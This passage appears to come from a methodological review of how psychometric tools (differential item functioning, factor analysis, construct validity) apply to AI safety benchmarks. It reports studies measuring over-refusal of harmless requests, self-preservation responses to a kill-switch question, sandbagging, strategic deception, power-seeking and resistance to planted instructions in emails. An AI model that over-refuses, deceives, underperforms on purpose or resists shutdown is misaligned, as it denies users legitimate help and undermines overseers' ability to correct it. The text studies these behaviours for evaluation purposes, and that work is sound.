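That study compared models with people, but the 2026 paper argues that we can't assume invariance between language models either. Its example is MMLU, which has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A developer who fine-tunes a model on legal text may raise its overall score considerably, but few people would call that a rise in general intelligence. The argument gives a reason why invariance might fail, but no estimate of how often it does.

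### DIF as a second dimension

In the early 1990s, Ackerman explained how DIF can arise even when an item has the same parameters in both groups, as did Shealy and Stout. The item must depend on a second trait, and models matched on the main trait must differ on the second. Ackerman and Ma call this combination a "perfect storm" because neither condition is enough alone.

On an agent probe with the parameters used earlier (d = −0.5, a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1.5), models with the same θ₁ can have different chances of passing. At θ₁ = 1, if the typical older model has θ₂ = −0.5 and the typical newer one has θ₂ = 0.5, their chances are 44% and 78%. An analyst who matches only on θ₁ will flag the probe, even though the same formula describes both generations.

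Matched groups can differ on the second trait even when the groups' averages on it are equal. If the traits have a variance of 1 and correlate at ρ in both groups, the expected difference at any given θ₁ is

(μ₂,new − μ₂,old) − ρ(μ₁,new − μ₁,old)

where the μ terms are group averages. Suppose newer models average 1 higher on the first trait and the same on the second, with ρ = 0.4. At the same θ₁, newer models are then 0.4 lower on the second trait. A newer model that ties with an average older one is weak for its generation, and so tends to be weak for its generation on the second trait too. The agent probe would seem 0.6 logits harder for newer models. If the correlation itself differs between the groups, the gap changes with θ₁ and the DIF is nonuniform.

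A simulation that Ackerman and Ma describe supports the explanation. Its 30 items ranged from pure measures of one trait to pure measures of another, and each of the two groups was stronger on a different trait. When the analysts matched test-takers on total score, both Mantel-Haenszel and SIBTEST flagged 18 of the items every time. When they matched on both traits, neither method flagged any.

A battery that measures more than one dimension shows no DIF if the two groups have identical distributions on the traits and combine them in the same way, so the absence of DIF is not evidence of a single dimension. If the groups combine their abilities differently, DIF can arise even when the trait distributions are identical. In another simulation, on four of the 30 items, one group could make up for weakness in one ability with strength in the other, while the second group needed both. Mantel-Haenszel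 and SIBTEST flagged three of those four items in 65% to 85% of trials, and in related work matching on both abilities did not remove the DIF. Agent probes could show this kind of DIF if some models have to notice the harmful email before they can refuse, while others run in a scaffold that flags it for them.

### Checking within each generation

A set of probes with DIF can look like a new dimension in pooled data. Suppose the 12 agent probes are easier for newer models than for older models at the same level of the old trait. After the evaluators control for that trait, newer models have positive residuals on all 12 probes and older models have negative ones, so the residuals correlate across probes.

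A difference between two model generations can make added probes correlate in the pooled data even if they are uncorrelated within each generation. Suppose scores are continuous, the generations are equal in size, and the newer models average one residual standard deviation higher on every added probe. Measured in those units from the pooled mean, the older models average −0.5 and the newer ones 0.5. For any pair of probes, the product of a generation's two averages is 0.25 in both generations, so the pooled covariance is 0.25. Each probe's pooled variance is 1 + 0.25, so the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20.

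A second dimension on which models of the same generation differ leaves correlation inside each generation too:

| What the added probes share | Pooled residual correlation | Within each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the old trait | 0 | 0 |
| A shift between generations | 0.20 | 0 |
| A dimension that varies within generations | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| A steady drift with release date | 0.25 | 0.08 |

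The two kinds of correlation can therefore be almost equal in pooled data. If a generation has 30 unrelated models and the residuals are unrelated, the average over the 66 pairs has a standard error of about 0.023, so this check is practical even for a small battery.

In the last row, the added probes become steadily easier for newer models, by two residual standard deviations between the oldest model and the newest, and splitting the sample in half removes only part of this drift. The remaining 0.08 is more than three standard errors from zero and could be mistaken for a latent dimension. Evaluators can remove the remaining drift by regressing the residuals on release date within each generation.

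Checking for correlation within each generation can also lead evaluators to dismiss a real change. If every developer began training against harmful emails at about the same time, newer models would all be better at resisting them, and the correlation within each generation would vanish. The response matrix would look the same if newer models had only learned the tool format. Correlation that remains within generations may still come from a shared scorer, a leak or a family of related models.

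Averaging the correlations over all pairs of probes can also hide DIF. If six of the added probes become easier for newer models and six become harder, by one residual standard deviation each, the pooled correlations are 0.20 for pairs that shift in the same direction and −0.20 for pairs that shift in opposite directions, with an average of about −0.02. Evaluators should therefore check the shift on each probe before averaging.

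*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied a similar split to 53 models on 56 benchmarks, recomputing each main result separately for models released before and after October 2024.

### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues tested for DIF between developers, using the HarmBench results of 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal and applied the Mantel-Haenszel test to each of the 398 items. They set the threshold by simulating 5,000 response matrices without DIF and recording the largest statistic in each. They ran a second screen with logistic regression.

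| Models matched on | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One overall refusal score | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for three kinds of request | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven harm topics | 2 | 5 |

The multidimensional explanation predicts the drop from 13 flags to 1. Direct, contextual and copyright requests draw on partly different traits, so two developers' models can score the same overall while differing on each kind of request.

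Stewart and colleagues warn that narrower matching can also hide real differences between developers. If one developer's models are unusually strict on all contextual requests, their contextual scores will be high, and the analyst will match them with other models that score high, which hides the strictness. This is more likely because the narrow scores come from the same items that are under test. In this example, the single flagged item would mean only that the developer's strictness is consistent across contextual requests.

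Some of the 13 flags may also come from poor matching. If the overall refusal scores came from the audit's one-dimensional two-parameter fit, which probably failed, models in the same band may not have had the same refusal level. The groups are small, averaging fewer than four Anthropic models per band, and models from one developer are not independent. The auditors did not purify their anchors because they doubted that groups this small were enough for the more elaborate methods.

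*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recalculated the difficulty and discrimination of 1,000 MMLU-Pro items after leaving out one developer at a time from a pool of 122 models, and the estimates stayed fairly stable. This result is more reassuring, but it is a weak test for DIF. If 15 of the 122 models come from one developer and pass an item 30 percentage points more often than the others, leaving them out lowers the item's pass rate by less than 4 points.

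### The same questions in other languages

DIF can be common between translations of a test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 questions in seven. The groups compared are the language versions, and the same models answered every version.

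They fitted a Rasch model for each language. To put each language on the English scale, they used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
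| Average size of the shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

Across both benchmarks, the average shift changes the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

Unequal discriminations could inflate these figures. Suppose models' average ability is 2 logits lower in Swahili than in English. An item with average discrimination then becomes 2 logits harder, but an item with half that discrimination becomes only 1 logit harder. A Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination, so it makes the second item look 1 logit easier in Swahili than it should. This false DIF is largest in the languages where models do worst. Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty for DIF because discriminations were too unstable across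 languages to supply anchors. Their models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may show less DIF.

Even a high rate of DIF between languages doesn't establish a new dimension, since the shifts in item difficulty may be the same for every model. Evaluators who add translated probes should recalibrate the probes' difficulties, then check whether translation lowers some models' scores more than others'.

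### Generation, ability and training method

Newer models are more capable than older ones, more often trained to reason at length before answering, and usually run in newer scaffolds. A DIF test between generations therefore shows the combined effect of all the differences that the trait score does not capture.

Meng and colleagues removed one of these factors by using LiveCodeBench, which needs no scaffold and whose problems carry difficulty labels from human programming contests. They divided 66 models at September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. They estimated each model's ability from 705 easy and medium problems, held it fixed, and fitted this formula to the 350 hard ones:

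log(P/(1 − P)) = αθ̂ + c + δG

Here c is each problem's easiness, α is the discrimination of the hard problems relative to the others, and δ is the extra advantage of newer models. With α = 1, δ was 0.40 logits (95% interval 0.16 to 0.67, from resampling problems), enough to raise a solve rate from 18% to 25%.

The effects of ability and generation are hard to separate here because a change in α can be offset by a change in δ. Lowering α by 0.17 to 0.83, the value Meng and colleagues estimated, raises δ by 0.34 to 0.74. This implies that newer models are about 2 logits more able on average, so each 0.1 increase in α lowers δ by about 0.2. δ reaches zero at α = 1.22. When they tried to estimate both parameters at once, the sign of δ depended on the starting values.

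The estimate of δ also depends on the choice of anchors. Before a small correction for bias, δ was 0.72 with only easy problems as anchors and 0.32 with only medium ones. Medium problems may themselves favour newer models, or the easy ones may be too easy to measure those models' ability.

Without OpenAI's models, the uncorrected estimate fell from 0.45 to 0.15, and resampling whole families gave an interval from −0.25 to 0.73. Comparing older and newer models within the same families gave a corrected estimate of 0.52, so differences between developers probably don't explain the whole effect, though most of the evidence for it still comes from OpenAI's models.

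The effect of reasoning training is less certain. Among the newer models, those trained to reason had an additional advantage of about 0.29 logits on hard problems, but the estimate was slightly negative in an earlier sample that included fewer models from one large family. Reasoning models also use more computation per answer, and this comparison does not separate the effect of that computation from the effect of training.

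Agent tasks add another difficulty because newer and older models may not share a scaffold. Among METR's longest tasks, Meng and colleagues found only one newer model that shared a scaffold with older ones. Some data sets have few or no older models. The 2025 mathematics contests in MathArena each had at most two models from before September 2024, which left almost no older models to match with the newer ones. Developers have since withdrawn the leading models of that period, so nobody can run them on new probes.

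Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by running added probes on older models while those are still available and running some newer models in the old scaffold. They can also test a model with its reasoning mode on and off, as LiveCodeBench does for Claude Opus 4. If switching the mode changes the model's results on the agent probes but not on the original scale, the cause is the reasoning mode and not the model's developer or release date.

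## What happens when safety and behaviour probes are added

Evaluators who extend a safety battery often add a whole new behaviour, such as flattering users or resisting shutdown. A behaviour with its own name may still not vary across models independently of the behaviours already in the battery. Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how often behaviours vary independently. One found a single general factor, and the other two found three factors each, though not the same three.

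### A general factor across 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Many scenarios put the model under growing pressure. In one, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites past success as a founder when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. Petrova and Burden dropped 27 scenarios on which every model got the same score, then ran a principal component analysis on a table of the 24 models by the 37 behaviours.

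The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. Parallel analysis kept one dimension, with an eigenvalue of 22.3 against a threshold of 5.3. Strategic deception had the highest loading, at 0.96.

A table this small is enough to establish a general factor. Twenty-one of the 24 models come from six developers, and if models from the same developer correlate at 0.6, the full set carries about as much information as ten independent models. But even ten unrelated models would typically give a largest eigenvalue of only 8 or 9.

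The table is much weaker evidence that no other dimension exists. To pass parallel analysis, the second eigenvalue had to reach about 4.5, nearly a third of the variance left over by the first. It was 2.9. A fairer comparison is with data simulated from a single factor with the reported loadings, which should give about 2.5, so 2.9 isn't a clear sign of a second dimension. But with 24 models, even this comparison would usually fail to detect a second trait on which five behaviours loaded 0.5.

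Petrova and Burden also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 as evidence of a common construct. With 37 columns, alpha is high almost regardless of structure. Two unrelated groups of behaviours, with correlations of 0.5 within each group, would give an alpha of 0.92.

One judge scored all 37 columns, so a halo effect could have raised every correlation. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with average human ratings on 50 transcripts. On about 450 transcripts, they correlated at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's scores and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's, and Claude showed almost no bias towards its own family. However, the judge and the human raters mostly disagreed about which specific failures a transcript contained (F1 of 0.11, where 1 is full agreement), as one would expect if the judge scored on general impression. A halo effect would need a loading of 0.73 on every score to produce the whole average correlation,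 so it may have inflated the general factor but probably didn't create it. Assigning different behaviours to different judges would show how much the halo effect contributed.

Capability is a more serious alternative explanation for the general factor. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the factor correlated with that score at 0.72 (95% interval about 0.40 to 0.88). Two behaviours that each load 0.78 on the factor correlate at 0.60, but that correlation would fall to about 0.42 among equally capable models. Petrova and Burden add that developers may train for many of these behaviours at once, which resembles Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

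### Why self-preservation ran against the factor

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that models with better scores elsewhere show less self-preserving behaviour, but their scoring guide implies the opposite. In its example, a model gets a 5 if it supports keeping its kill switch when a user asks whether it would want the switch removed. Unless they reversed the scores before the analysis, a negative loading means that the generally better-behaved models gave slightly worse answers about shutdown.

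Self-preservation's loading on the general factor is too small to support either reading. With 24 models, the loading's 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, and the factor explains about 1% of the variance in self-preservation. Even the strongest negative correlation between self-preservation and another behaviour, −0.26, could be due to chance. Self-preservation therefore appears roughly unrelated to the rest.

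That could make it a separate trait, but one behaviour can't establish a dimension, and there are more ordinary explanations. The kill-switch question asks for an opinion, while many other scenarios test what a model does, and Contreras found that models' descriptions of themselves barely predicted their behaviour. Loadings also fall when scores vary little. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and evaluation awareness both averaged 4.83 out of 5 and loaded only 0.23 and 0.37. Stewart and colleagues found that three of four plausible refusal datasets in HELM Safety were saturated.

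### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the 134 of their 192 AI models that had a valid score on every retained item. They fitted a separate item response model to each of eight benchmarks, which gave every AI model eight ability estimates, and then factor-analysed those estimates. As a check, they fitted models with one to four dimensions directly to 5,055 items, using four-fifths of the AI models at a time to predict the rest.

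| Dimensions | Variance explained, eight abilities | Fit, eight abilities | BIC, single items | Held-out log-likelihood, single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 | 582,104 | −281,521 |
| 2 | 69% | CFI 0.88 | 570,869 | −266,803 |
| 3 | 77% | CFI 0.97 | 573,025 | −260,009 |
| 4 | | | 582,976 | −257,724 |

RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, and values below 0.06 count as a close fit. A single factor clearly does not fit. The evidence for a third factor is weaker. Eight columns have only 28 correlations, and three factors leave seven degrees of freedom, so a high CFI is easier to reach. On single items, the two-dimensional model had the best BIC. Adding a third dimension still improved held-out predictions by about 0.010 per response, compared with 0.022 for the second, but the held-out models often had related models among the fitted ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues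 treat "at least two" as the firm result.

They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (0.01), while strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65. The factors also line up with how each benchmark was scored:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models acting as judges |
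| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Two of the three factors, truthfulness and contextual harm, rest on two benchmarks each. Each factor therefore depends on a single correlation, 0.52 for truthfulness and 0.58 for contextual harm, and removing either benchmark would leave only unique variance in the other. The benchmarks' content doesn't explain the pairs well. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test refusal of harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but neither loaded on HarmBench's strictness factor. AdvBench instead loaded with a health benchmark that is also scored by string matching, so the contextual-harm factor may be a method factor, produced by shared scoring. Evaluators could test this without running any model again by rescoring the saved AdvBench responses with HarmBench's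 judge. If AdvBench then loaded on the strictness factor, the contextual-harm factor would have come largely from the scorer.

The grouping is also incomplete. AHB, a set of adversarially styled harmful requests, correlated at −0.56 with TruthfulQA even though their two factors are unrelated, so at least one of them must depend on more than its own factor.

### An added test can be the opposite pole

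OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) created such prompts in *OR-Bench* by having a language model rewrite harmful requests as safe ones. For the hard subset, they kept about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, passing OR-Bench-Hard correlated negatively with passing HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (between −0.77 and −0.67).

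A strong negative correlation between two tests is as consistent with an existing trait as with a new one. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and −0.8 on a single factor correlate at −0.72, the product of their loadings. Reversing a test's scores changes the signs of its correlations but leaves every eigenvalue the same, so the number of dimensions doesn't depend on which answer counts as a pass. Even when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single dimension to the items, both poles of the strictness axis appeared on it, with loadings of 0.92 for HarmBench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard.

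Some software allows only positive discriminations, which can create a false dimension when added probes load negatively on the old trait. Suppose evaluators add 12 harmless agent tasks to the invented refusal battery, each with a loading of −0.6 on that trait. The software will set their discriminations near zero, leaving a residual correlation of 0.36 between each pair of added tasks, and a test of residual correlations will falsely indicate a new trait. Evaluators can avoid this by allowing negative loadings or by reversing the tasks' scores before fitting the model.

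The scoring direction matters for averages. The abilities on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had an average correlation of −0.18 as scored, and 0.78 after Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed OR-Bench-Hard. After the reversal, a 25-item adaptive test recovered the ranking on the three-benchmark average with a rank correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But the reversed average measures strictness rather than safety, since a model that refuses everything comes first. It may still be a useful description of a model.

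Opposite poles are also a matter of degree. Suppose models differ in strictness, s, and in discernment, k, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the two are unrelated. Strictness helps with harmful requests and hurts with harmless ones, while discernment helps with both:

refusing harmful requests = k + s

answering harmless requests = k − s

The correlation between the two scores is

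(Var k − Var s) / (Var k + Var s)

A correlation of −0.72 means that strictness varies about six times as much as discernment. If the two varied equally, the correlation would be zero and the added test would seem to measure an independent trait, even with the same probes and formula.

Published correlations vary this much between samples. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones across 32 models, and *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports 0.84 on newer tests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful prompts in 21 open-weight models (r = −0.03, 95% interval about −0.46 to 0.41). On their version of the test, Qwen-2.5-7B did well at both tasks, while Airavata-7B refused 41% of harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of harmful ones,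 so the two models differ in discernment. The near-zero correlation may also partly reflect a floor effect, because several models almost never complied with harmful prompts.

The choice of prompts also matters. Cui and colleagues selected prompts that leading models refuse, which favours prompts where a model's strictness affects whether it answers. XSTest, an older over-refusal test, had a weak negative correlation with the over-refusal score in *SSP-Bench*. XSTest may measure a separate aspect of over-refusal, but the correlation may instead be a ceiling effect, because Cui and colleagues had already noted that strong models answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts.

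### Many variants of the same base models

Released models differ in developer, size, date and training all at once. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) instead made their own populations of model variants. They started with Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They pushed each model towards one trait at a time, using system prompts, eight worked examples, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, or reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. Then they measured every variant on 24 traits.

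The factor analysis used 19 of these traits and 73 to 89 variants of each model. Before fitting, Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average effect. Fine-tuning moved models in a characteristic direction whatever trait it targeted. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, drifted towards its base version. Without the subtraction, differences between methods could have appeared as a dimension.

Parallel analysis supported three factors for the two Qwen models and four for Nemotron, and the researchers kept three:

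- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and care for the user, as opposed to punitiveness and spite
- honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

Each factor matched the consensus of the other two models with a congruence of at least 0.92. A congruence of 1 means the loadings are proportional, and random data rarely exceed 0.58. Self-preservation again did not belong to any factor; its largest loading was −0.07.

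An advantage of sampling variants of one model is that they share a developer, a release date and most of their capability, so differences in these can't easily produce the factors. Elicitation also creates variation in behaviours that released models hardly show, and it reveals the direction of effects between traits, which a correlation cannot. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 on the study's standardised scale, but in general the effect of fine-tuning one trait on another poorly predicted the reverse effect (ρ = 0.18).

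The main drawback is that the researchers choose the population. A run moved its target trait about four times as far as it typically moved other traits, so the four or so runs that target a trait, out of about 80, can supply a third or more of that trait's variance. A different list of targets could therefore give different factors. The close match between models is also less independent than it looks, because all three received the same demonstrations and had the same judge, and two are closely related. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the training material from those of the model. With only the runs fine-tuned towards a trait, parallel analysis supported one or two factors, but 14 to 18 rows per model are too few to establish the number.

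Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, also studied variants but found one dominant dimension. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and measured how much each of eight kinds of misbehaviour increased on unrelated prompts. The first component explained 77.5% of the variance in these changes. The second, dominated by deception, explained 9.8%.

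The two studies removed different sources of variation. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile, so most of what remained was how susceptible each of the eight models was to bad training. Ministral-3-14B changed a great deal and Qwen3.8-27B hardly at all, and a difference like that shifts every behaviour together. Hunter and colleagues held the base model fixed and varied the training target. Models can differ along a general factor of susceptibility even if each model can change in several directions. For this purpose, the 104 fine-tunes are also closer to eight independent observations than to 104.

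### Predictions for a new behaviour probe

The different counts answer different questions.

| Study | Rows | Columns | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 released models | 37 behaviours | 1 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 released models | 8 benchmarks | 3, or at least 2 |
| Hunter and colleagues | 73 to 89 variants of each of 3 models | 19 traits | 3 |
| Domingues and colleagues | 104 fine-tunes of 8 models | Changes in 8 behaviours | 1 dominant |

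The choice of behaviours explains part of the disagreement between the two studies of released models. Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours do not include over-refusal, so their battery covered only one end of the strictness dimension. Their honesty scenarios test whether a model stays truthful under pressure, whereas TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Batteries limited to harmful requests tend to look even simpler. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran 61 configurations of 16 models on harmful requests in ten languages, and the first eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second. On another set of such requests, the ratio was only 3.3.

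Suppose evaluators add probes that test whether a model hides its mistakes from the user. If the general factor extends to this behaviour, the average over two dozen probes should load on that factor at about 0.8. If the average has a reliability of 0.9, each probe has a reliability of about 0.27 and a loading of only about 0.43, so a weak result on one probe would not be evidence against the general factor. If hiding mistakes belongs with truthfulness in the three-factor safety study, it should be nearly unrelated to refusal. If Hunter and colleagues' factors hold, variants pushed towards honesty or cooperation should hide fewer mistakes, while variants pushed towards power-seeking should hide about as many as before.

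The studies disagree most about how pairs of behaviours correlate. Petrova and Burden's loadings imply that honesty and avoiding power-seeking correlate at about 0.64 (0.87 × 0.74). Hunter and colleagues place honesty-humility and power-seeking mainly on separate, uncorrelated factors, which implies a correlation much nearer zero among variants.

A common battery could find the reason. It would need at least four tests each of direct refusal, answering harmless lookalikes, factual truthfulness, honesty under pressure, power-seeking and self-preservation. The evaluators would run it on about 60 released models from as many families as possible, and on 80 or so variants of each of several base models, with two unrelated scorers for every response. They would then compare the results:

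| Result | Likely reason for the different counts |
|---|---|
| Released models and variants show the same factors | The earlier studies measured different behaviours |
| Released models show one factor, variants show several | Capability or overall training effort links the behaviours across developers |
| The factors change with the scorer | Scoring methods produced some of the dimensions |

With 60 independent models, a correlation of 0.64 is easy to distinguish from zero. Four tests of self-preservation would also show whether it is a separate trait, which neither study could determine from a single column of scores.

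## When a new dimension is a new construct

An evaluator who finds a second dimension can make claims of three different strengths about it.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension fits badly | Residual correlations, or a better fit with two dimensions | Whether the misfit follows a consistent pattern |
| This pool of models has a stable second dimension | The same pattern in other probes and in separate halves of the pool | Whether the pattern comes from the models or from the test |
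| The dimension reflects a distinct attribute of the models | Results that change with the attribute and stay the same when only the format changes | How far the attribute extends to new situations |

The HarmBench audit clearly supports the claim that a single dimension fits badly. Stewart and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of the real results with those of random pass/fail tables with the same shape and pass rates. They call this evidence against one dimension, but not a count of the factors, and add that their exploratory models do not show which constructs the extra dimensions represent.

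### Two views of validity

Under the strict standard in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Sühr and colleagues apply this definition to AI tests and warn that establishing the existence of one construct can take several years and many publications.

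Good statistical fit doesn't meet this standard. In their earlier paper on latent variables, Borsboom and colleagues recall a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the results fitted the Rasch model perfectly. They also note that a model with one continuous factor implies the same correlations as a model that sorts subjects into two types. The correlations among the 12 agent probes could therefore come from continuous differences in resistance to harmful emails, or from a division between models that had a certain kind of training and models that did not. Principal components are even weaker evidence. Borsboom (2006) notes that the method builds components from the observations, so it cannot by itself justify treating the components as causes.

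On the rival view, a trait score is a summary, and is good enough if it helps people predict what models will do. Freiesleben (2026) defends a more demanding version in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and that interpretability research has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours. Capability terms can still be useful for describing and predicting behaviour. To give them a definite meaning, he uses the nomological network, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955 as a map of how a construct should relate to other constructs and to test results. Evaluators draw the map first and then check whether the correlations match it. For the agent probes, they might predict that resistance to harmful emails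 correlates with resistance to harmful instructions on web pages, but not with skill at sorting email.

Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, the dissertation behind the 2004 paper, objects that too many attributes fit any such network. "Whatever goes with general knowledge and against criminal behaviour" describes intelligence, but also many other attributes. Usefulness is also too loose a standard, because a test can be useful for reasons unrelated to what it measures. Freiesleben replies that networks in psychology contain few relations because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas it is easy to run the same language model on more tasks.

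The choice between these views depends on what the evaluators will do with the score. A predictive summary is enough to choose among current models for current tasks. It is less reliable once a developer changes how it trains its models, because the change may affect only some causes of the score. Evaluators can also avoid the dispute by publishing an index. Borsboom's example is socioeconomic status, which researchers construct from income, education and neighbourhood without assuming that a single attribute produces all three. A safety index could similarly combine chat and agent results, with weights chosen for their usefulness.

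### Distinct traits that correlate perfectly

The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, since both depend on the strength and distance of the same discharge. But as Borsboom points out, measuring one is still not measuring the other.

Current AI models may have a similar common cause. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that one ability dominates benchmark results because language models share a basic training objective, predicting internet text. If so, the single dimension partly reflects how developers now build models.

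Suppose refusal in chat and refusal in agent tasks each have a variance of 1 across models. Overall safety effort, which affects both equally, accounts for 0.97 of that variance, and training specific to each trait accounts for the other 0.03. The traits then correlate at 0.97, and a second score adds almost nothing. But if a new developer trains heavily on chat requests alone, its model could score two standard deviations higher on chat refusal than on agent refusal. Evaluators can report one score for the current pool of models, but they should keep running both sets of probes.

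### When a second dimension is small enough to ignore

Under Stout's essential dimensionality, a factor doesn't count if its contribution to the average residual covariance vanishes as the test grows. Stout applies the same condition to any subtest that makes up a fixed share of the test. He describes three situations that satisfy it:

- Very few items depend on another trait. An example is a mathematics test in which only items 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are verbal.
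- Each extra trait affects only a handful of items, and the extra traits are unrelated. In a reading test with five questions per paragraph, the share of pairs that come from the same paragraph is 4/(N − 1), which is 8% for 50 questions and 0.8% for 500.
- Many items depend on another trait, but only very weakly.

A test in which every tenth item is verbal is not essentially one-dimensional, because the verbal items form a subtest with its own trait. In an essentially one-dimensional test, long subtests of this kind all rank people in the same order, so a single score is enough.

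A real battery has a fixed length, so analysts need a cutoff for treating it as essentially one-dimensional. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) uses several, including a value below 0.20 on an index called DETECT. This index is 100 times the average residual covariance over all pairs of items, with the sign reversed for pairs from different clusters. Suppose each pair of agent probes has a residual covariance of 0.04, which is a correlation of 0.16 at pass rates of 50%, and all other pairs have a residual covariance of zero. The 12 agent probes supply 66 of the 1,326 pairs in the 52-probe battery, so DETECT is 100 × 0.04 × 66/1,326, or 0.199. This is just below the cutoff, although nearly a quarter of the probes share a second trait. Adding a thirteenth agent probe would raise the index to 0.23, above the cutoff. Evaluators should therefore also calculate the index for the added probes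 alone, where it is 4.

The opposite mistake is to give a factor its own score because it is statistically significant, even if it is as small as the difference between STEM and other questions in MMLU. A second score is worth reporting if it would change a decision about some of the models.

### Replication and outside outcomes

Evaluators can test whether a dimension is more than a quirk of 12 probes by having other people write new ones and running them on model families that were not in the original pool. The result they should expect depends on how reliably each set measures the second trait. If k probes have an average residual correlation of r, the reliability of their average residual is

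kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.15, the reliability is 0.68 for the 12 original agent probes and 0.81 for 24 new ones. If both sets measure the same second trait, models' average residuals on the two sets should correlate at √(0.68 × 0.81), or 0.74. A correlation near zero would mean the dimension is specific to the first set of probes.

The dimension should also predict something outside the battery, which is part of what Bean and colleagues call predictive validity. Because almost any safety score will predict some safety outcome, the relevant quantity is incremental prediction, the improvement over the old score alone. Suppose the outcome is how often each model resists planted instructions during a pilot deployment. It correlates at 0.50 with the original score and 0.70 with the agent score, and the two scores correlate at 0.76. The share of variance explained rises by

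(0.70 − 0.50 × 0.76)² / (1 − 0.76²) = 0.24

so the two scores together explain 49% of the variance, compared with 25% for the original score.

Measurement error can produce a smaller gain even when there is only one trait, because a second noisy measurement of that trait still adds information. Suppose the outcome correlates at 0.7 with a single trait, and the old and new scores have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. Adding the new score then raises the explained variance by about 0.02, which would be highly significant with 300 independent models. Evaluators should compare the observed gain with gains in data simulated from one trait. The pilot also needs a different scaffold and scorer from the agent probes. Otherwise, a method factor could predict the outcome as well as a real trait would.

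### Moving one behaviour without another

On the causal view, the most direct evidence that two traits are distinct comes from changing one and checking whether the other changes. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* for behaviours that many evaluations combine in one sycophancy score. They defined sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement as repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise as exaggerated flattery of the user. Their main experiments used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim.

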